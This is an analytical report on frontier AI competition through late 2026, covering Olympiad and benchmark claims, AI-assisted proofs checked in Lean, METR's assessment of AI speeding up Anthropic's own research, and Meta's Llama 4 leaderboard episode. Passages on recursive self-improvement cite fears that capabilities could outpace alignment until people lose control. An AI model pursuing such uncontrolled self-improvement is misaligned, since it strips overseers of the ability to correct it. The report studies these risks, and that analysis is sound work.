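The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems, each worth seven points. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had solved five of that year's problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

Three former Olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company. The IMO's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's, using the same criteria as for the students. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which the organisers don't publish, and that losing a single point would have meant silver.

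The companies also quarrelled about timing. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, soon after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind waited until Monday. Demis Hassabis said his company had respected the IMO board's request to hold results back until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Noam Brown of OpenAI said an organiser had asked the company only to wait for the end of the ceremony, which it did. OpenAI had relied on a weaker grading instead of joining the official one, so both accounts may be true.

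Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying the organization could not validate the two companies' methods, including how much computing they used and whether people had helped. The article adds that models often produce many solutions and submit the best, as if several students had worked separately and handed in only the best paper. The models on sale at the time did much worse. In a parallel test by the website MathArena, none of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 produced a completely correct solution.

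### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. Each has a definite answer that a program can check, so a model doesn't have to supply a proof. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of it, or two or three problems out of 50. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

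The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. Wrong answer keys must have lowered some earlier scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 percent of Tier 4 had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that could solve the rest would have scored 58 percent, not 5. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, while its rivals have not.

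ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can learn a new task by trying it. The model enters a small game with no instructions and must work out the rules and goal from the effects of its moves. People can solve all the games. The best frontier model scored 0.5 percent at the test's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September.

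On the same day, ARC Prize published another Astra score, 99.9 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the scores differ because of the harness, the game's equivalent of a coding agent's scaffold. ARC Prize's standard harness treats all developers' models alike, while the other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a model's context. These features matter in a long game because a model that loses its earlier reasoning may have to work out the rules again. OpenAI had already raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6, by changing two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from step to step and compressed its history.

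Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, more than the 32.5-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the standard harness. OpenAI said in its launch material that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". That fairly describes what a customer can get by using Astra with OpenAI's software, but comparing the 99.9 percent score with a rival's score on the standard harness would be misleading. ARC Prize uses 62.7 percent for comparisons.

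### Problems with no answer key

In the second half of 2026 the companies increasingly competed over problems that nobody had solved. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. He announced it on X, writing "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". Several independent mathematicians have since verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anyone with the formulas can check a counterexample by direct calculation, so announcing it before review did little harm.

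Long proofs are much harder to check, so the companies increasingly publish them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a five-year project to do the same.

In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that includes a smooth outside force. The problem asks whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down, for example by predicting infinite speed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted papers the same day on fluid equations with an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic.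 Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. (Mehta gives the number as 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.) OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. No group of referees could read so many papers quickly, so mathematicians have to rely on Lean or choose which papers to read.

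Google has published fewer results. The Russian news site Nakanune reports that researchers from Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove that eight smaller copies of any three-dimensional convex shape are enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can contain two of its corners. According to Iran's Mehr News Agency, Google's agents also wrote about 1.8 million lines of Lean to check the Weil conjectures, which Pierre Deligne finished proving in 1974.

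### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function of a complex number s. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it has a standard extension to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

The zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for the primes up to x is off by less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), for all but small x. At one trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes. The actual error there is only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). But if the hypothesis is true, the limit also holds for numbers far too large to check by counting.

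In August an unreleased Claude model had raised a known lower bound for these zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code but no ordinary paper.

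Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used calculus to detect repeated zeros of a function, but whole numbers have no convenient equivalent, so Alpöge replaced this step with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's account of Claude's most surprising suggestion, which was to make the chain about √X steps long for a sum over numbers up to X. Alpöge says he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

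Anthropic did not comment at first, so the evidence for the proof comes from outside checks, and it is strong. The day after the announcement, volunteers from the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records separate checks at MIT. Sutherland ran them with help from Claude Code, but the programs that produced the results don't depend on Claude, and he published the files so that others could repeat the work.

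### What Lean checks and what people must judge

Most of Lean is software that makes proofs easier to write. A small program called the kernel does the checking, by testing each step against a few logical axioms. It can't tell whether a proof is interesting or explains anything. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "checked in Lean", which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them as follows:

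1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which specialists had vetted.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **Does it exploit a fault in Lean?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

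The last question is serious. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug in Lean that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's code, so Lean's own kernel would not have been enough. But a false proof would also have to get past nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, and con-leche, whose makers have a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

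Only people can answer the first question. A careless definition of the zeta function, for example, could make a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis wrong. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, and Mathlib gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge. Suppose someone defined the zeta function as 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, without the extension. The sum doesn't converge at s = 3/4, so Lean would count 3/4 as a zero. Its real part isn't 1/2, so anyone could "disprove" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines that every kernel would accept. Mathlib's actual definition avoids this.

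The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had agreed on the formal statement before anyone had a proof. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, nobody had found a fault in the logic of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but mathematicians were still arguing about whether it answers the original question.

OpenAI took more care with its next big claim. On 26 October it announced progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous basis for equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists spent the next two weeks checking that OpenAI's Lean code matched the problem. They concluded that the code solves the first of the problem's two parts, but said they did not fully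 understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. OpenAI chose the physicists, but it published the code, so others can check their judgement.

A verified proof may still teach mathematicians very little. Alpöge accepted that his code was "full of garbage". Volunteers who tried deleting unused parts could remove only about 8 percent, and their version wouldn't compile. On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic published a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, but nobody had read even this version in full. Sernau expanded all the nested definitions into one long argument, simplified it with Claude and then repackaged it, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

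Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version with several tools and found no errors. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he is also using Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write an explanation, which had reached 265 pages and was still incomplete. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. It had not decided how its rules apply to a proof found with AI.

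### What the competition changed

Competition probably brought the Riemann proof forward. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November, 41 days later. The week before OpenAI's announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. In Gan's model, immediate publication slows companies down, but here a rival used a company's published result within weeks. This may be because mathematicians still gain credit for a theorem after they publish it, whereas a company that publishes a training method gives away its advantage.

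The companies often announced results before outsiders could check everything:

| Result | Announced | What outsiders could check at first |
|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills, first part (OpenAI) | 26 October | Nothing, until the committee reported on 10 November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | All the Lean code, but no readable proof |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | A 79-page paper, without a numerical certificate it depends on |
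| A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory (Google DeepMind) | Early December | Two papers, but not the Lean code |

*With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times) describes the missing certificate, and *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) describes the missing code. Both could be released soon, and a company may want to tidy its files first. But the company gets press coverage on the day it announces a result, while rivals can't build on the result or find mistakes in it until the files are released.

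Alpöge's haste seems to have been partly personal. He messaged Dario Amodei late on Sunday 15 November and announced the proof on Friday, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible", mentioned "a constraint to respect" and wrote that he could not bear to wait any longer. The constraint may have been the listing, though he didn't say so. Announcing the proof a few days earlier would have done more to raise the price at which Anthropic sold its shares, so the timing does little to suggest that he wanted to promote the company.

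Other mathematicians also felt rushed. Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the Riemann hypothesis without AI for almost 12 years, released an incomplete draft on the same day and said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission". His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it outrageous that Alpöge had published a proof he did not fully understand, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Conrad also said that Masullo had avoided AI partly because a model might use his ideas without crediting him. A programmer who was shortening Alpöge's proof on a $100 ChatGPT plan had done about 70 percent of the work when Anthropic's staff, with far more computing power, overtook him.

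None of this shows that a company skipped a safety test. Announcing a theorem too early is much less dangerous than releasing a model too early, because Lean can expose a false proof within a day or so, and developers have no comparable program for checking that a model is safe. The unreleased models matter more for safety, because they were solving these problems before outsiders could examine the models.

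Mathematical results can be dangerous if they help to break encryption. In early December AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, listed as a rumour a Washington Post report that technology companies were speeding up encryption upgrades after the US National Security Agency warned them about an unpublished AI discovery. The page also listed an announcement by Anthropic that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. According to the page, specialists had already discussed the results at an invitation-only meeting in November. If these reports are right, Anthropic showed the work to experts before announcing it, although an earlier announcement would have brought it more attention.

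## Using AI to build AI: what METR found inside Anthropic

The unreleased models that prove theorems can also help build their successors. A company whose models speed up its research gets better models sooner, and these can speed up its research again. If its rivals can't do the same, its lead should grow. Suppose a company that is seven weeks ahead doubles its pace while its rival keeps its old pace. After a year, the rival will need about 59 more weeks to match the models the leader has by then. If both companies double their pace, the gap between their models stays the same size, and the rival will need only three and a half weeks to match the leader's models at any given time.

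### Faster research and recursive self-improvement

At present, AI mostly speeds up the companies' human-led research. People choose the questions, hand parts of the work to agents and judge the results. The work that people still do limits the speedup. If agents did 60 percent of the work instantly, the whole job would be only 2.5 times as fast. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do the whole job, including deciding what to try next, so no human step would slow them down.

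Even that wouldn't have to lead to runaway growth. Suppose the first generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation does enough of the research to cut the time for the next by a fifth. Successive generations would take 6 months, 4.8 months, 3.84 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into 30 months. But if each generation also needed 25 percent more work than the last, because the easy improvements were gone, the two effects would cancel out and every generation would take six months.

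Some people hope such systems would find new ways to align AI with human intentions. But according to Fortune (2026), many safety experts fear that other abilities would improve faster than alignment, until people could no longer control the systems.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the staff reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it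 free use of their models.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. METR calls it highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

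The main measurement behind this is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two.

The interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every reasonable way of analysing them. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analytical choices, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR has two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate their abilities, which would make later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case Anthropic's scores alone are probably the better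 guide.

A comparison with rivals' released models points towards the lower figure, or towards a faster pace at every company. If all the companies had once moved at the same speed and only Anthropic had sped up, it would have gained about eleven months on the others in a year. But Epoch's index puts GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2. This is probably because Anthropic started from behind, as Naam argues, because its rivals have sped up too, and because some of its lead is in models it hasn't released.

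METR saw models that the public hasn't. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October. These models affect the result a good deal. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

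They also bear on whether progress sped up or simply jumped once. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above earlier Claude models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have been an unusually large model, in which case later progress would fall back towards the old pace. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit this explanation but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's.

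### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, it adds 0.72 and other causes add 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.18 times the old rate. AI therefore raises its pace from 1.18 to 1.9, or by about 60 percent, which is well short of a doubling. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other figures.

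| Estimate | Pace compared with the old rate | Added by AI, at 80 percent | Pace without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| High figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 3.0 | 1.60 | 1.40 |

These sums are rough, because the 1.9 is an average over a year and the 80 percent describes the end of it. The 80 percent is also the weakest number in the assessment. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence for it, and two economists who used public information, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company could also speed up its models' progress by hiring more researchers,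 buying more data or using more computing power for experiments, without a larger final training run.

The public evidence for AI's contribution comes mostly from employees' opinions. In informal Slack polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was half that. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

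Such claims are extraordinary if taken literally. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as letting its technical staff do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The article calls this very unlikely.

In a METR (2026) survey, AI users gave more modest estimates. The median participant thought that AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. People may report speed even when they are asked about value. Experiments would be better evidence, but they are becoming harder to run. METR started a new trial in August 2025, after an earlier one had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains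 that many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do some of the work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results understate its benefit.

Counting finished work avoids relying on opinion, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the figure, and all of them put the gain in a researcher's output above twofold. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and notes that others at METR disagree with him.

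Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up the same training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is impressive, and faster code saves computing power, but speeding up code is just the kind of task that reinforcement learning suits best.

Progress on less clear-cut work is much harder to see, so METR says it could be overestimating the acceleration. It could also be underestimating the acceleration, since some growth rates seem to have risen again recently. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists their research rather than making whole contributions by itself, though METR saw signs that this will soon change.

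### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when two conditions hold. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that the cause is plausibly the automation of research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

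Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

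The next Risk Report, published on 14 August, directly addressed acceleration. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction because its models had become too capable for its best tests, according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

METR had access to a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers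 more than "less than two".

The public report's wording was accurate as a best guess, but it would have led readers to conclude that Anthropic was below its threshold. It left out the most important point, which readers of the private report would have understood, that Anthropic might already be above it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

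In early November, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on METR's findings, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

Whether Anthropic has reached the doubling described in its policy depends on the baseline. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, whereas METR used Anthropic's average between March 2024 and October 2025 and warns that this may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were a quarter faster, the speed-up would be 1.5, not 1.9. However, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling to meet the threshold, and METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months. If the speed-up is already 1.9 and Anthropic expects its models to help more next year, it would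 be hard for the company to argue that it is below two.

On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" analyzing Anthropic's own speed and where it stood under the policy. Until Anthropic publishes its reasoning, outsiders have only one index, a range of estimates and a sentence in a prospectus to judge whether it has passed the threshold.

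### What OpenAI and the others disclose

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI, but less about how this affects the pace of its model development. In September it reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. In May, agents were still running for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher by usage used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's list prices, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000.

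Hours of running time measure how much OpenAI uses agents, but are a poor measure of what it gains from them. An agent that spends eight hours on a wrong idea counts as much as one that spends eight hours fixing a serious bug. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had to step in at least once. High-level planning was only a tiny share of the agents' output. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than a year earlier.

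Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team dropped its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI connects the decline with its agents, which its staff find very good at solving such problems. This small finding is more persuasive than the totals because attendance was not meant to measure AI's usefulness, so it is less likely to be biased in OpenAI's favor. It also fits the pattern that agents have taken over support work sooner than decisions about what to study.

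OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. Its November update partly supports this, since the agents got much better at hard tasks but barely more reliable on short ones. Anthropic may have the same gap, but it might not show up in the AECI because the index relies on tasks with checkable answers.

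Google has published less. With Gemini 4 Argon it released a chart of how often its agents succeed on internal tasks of different lengths, but the chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show a trend. Naam urges Anthropic and the other companies to match what OpenAI has published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside the four companies.

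The companies' disclosures are too uneven to show which of them has sped up its research most by using AI. Anthropic's figure describes the pace of its models, OpenAI's figures describe the work that goes into OpenAI's models, and Google's describes success on single tasks. A company could lead on one of these measures and trail on the others.

### Testing Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more:

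1. Models improve through larger training runs and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year. If growth in training compute stays the same, doubling the total from 2 units to 4 means raising the contribution of better methods from 1 to 3.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for other assumptions and gives a range of four to nine.
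3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To sustain the doubled pace, the gain has to keep growing, and by now it may be about tenfold.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. But the two figures are further apart under METR's estimate of AI's share. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, other causes would raise the contribution of better methods from 1 to 1.36, and AI would raise it from 1.36 to 2.8. AI would then have multiplied the contribution by 2.06, which takes about 4.2 times the labour. Starting from the 1.4 that METR found across all developers gives 2.4 times the labour. The third step would raise both results, but a gain of two to five times is far below the twelvefold gain that staff report.

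OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday allows a rough check. If agents got as much done per hour as people, the total labour would be 4.1 times what the people provide alone. On Cotra's assumptions, that would double the pace of discovery and raise the overall pace by about half. Agents probably get less done per hour on average, although a good agent can do some tasks much faster than a person.

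Cotra's more alarming claim is that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, if each acceleration helps produce the next. Doubling the pace again, to four times the old rate, would require better methods to contribute 7 units instead of 3. Under the square-root rule, that takes 49 times the original labour, up from nine times for the first doubling. The productivity gain that staff reported doubled in a few months. If the real gain doubled every four months, Anthropic would get from nine times to 49 times in about ten months, so Cotra's conclusion does follow if growth is fast enough.

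However, this holds only if the Slack polls, the evidence METR trusts least, are right about the rate of growth. If the real gain doubled once a year, the same step would take almost two and a half years. It would also take longer if experiments mattered more than labour. If labour counted for a third instead of a half, the researchers' gain would have to rise from 27 times to 343 times, which would take about 15 months even at the faster rate. Neither calculation accounts for discoveries becoming harder to make, which Cotra herself assumes in her third step.

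Progress at four times the old pace would still not mean superintelligence. Scores on benchmarks with clear answers can rise steeply while models stay poor at choosing worthwhile questions, and the models that Kinniment and colleagues tested in November couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful. The extrapolation is best treated as a possibility that nobody has ruled out. It also shouldn't be dismissed as the view of habitual pessimists, because Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with the modelling, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

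Knowing the bottlenecks would settle the matter. METR found no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident of this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version.

### Secrecy towards rivals

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Even the people at METR and Anthropic who saw the evidence are unsure how to interpret it.

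Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential details that might help its competitors go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He justified them by saying that the information is commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR.

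The second reason is serious, because if Anthropic disclosed a technique that had doubled its pace, four other companies would copy it within months. But both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety and how much protects Anthropic's lead. Under Gan's model, secrecy may even reduce safety, since companies that had to share their findings at once would have less to gain by racing. That holds only if every company shares, because one that publishes alone just helps its rivals.

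The redactions that have nothing to do with technique are harder to defend. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. A rival learns much less from how fast a company is moving than from how it does so, and OpenAI has published monthly success rates for its own agents. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that says it is about to reach its own threshold. In its spring study of four companies, by contrast, METR noted few redactions that affected its conclusions.

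Even without the methods, a rival has a strong reason to spend more on automated research if it knows that such research has doubled another company's pace, and the headline of METR's assessment has already given every competitor that reason. Secrecy carries its own danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies find it harder to hold back together when each can hide its progress until release. Anthropic could reduce both problems by giving the full evidence to a government body or several independent reviewers, who could check METR's judgement without passing on the methods.

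Competition shaped what the public could learn here, as Anthropic itself says. Its statement is the most direct evidence in the cases so far that rivalry changed something important to safety. But Anthropic also gave METR more access than it had to, and without that access the public would have had to rely much more on Anthropic's own statements about its speed.

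## How Meta and xAI tried to catch up

If AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies, a company without a leading model should find it harder to catch up. Meta and xAI both started behind and spent heavily to close the gap. They are also a rough test of the idea that companies that are behind in a race cut safety most. In the race experiment with human players, those who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development.

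### Llama 4 and the Arena ranking

Meta released two open-weight Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement said an "experimental chat version" of the larger one, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. That score put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which came 32nd when Arena tested it.

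Arena changed its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained on benchmark questions. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Arena before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing the best one raises the score even if all the variants are equally good. If each score had a random error of about 10 points, the best of 27 would on average be about 20 points too high.

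Epoch AI scores the released Maverick at 133.1 on its capability index (ECI), the same as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the previous December. The episode misled people about how good Meta's model was, but it isn't evidence that Meta cut safety testing.

### The hiring drive

Mark Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding Meta's AI division. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI then wound down its work with Scale, much as Anthropic had cut off Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it.

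Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta, called this fake news. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted about $250 million after meeting Zuckerberg. Bloomberg reported a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models.

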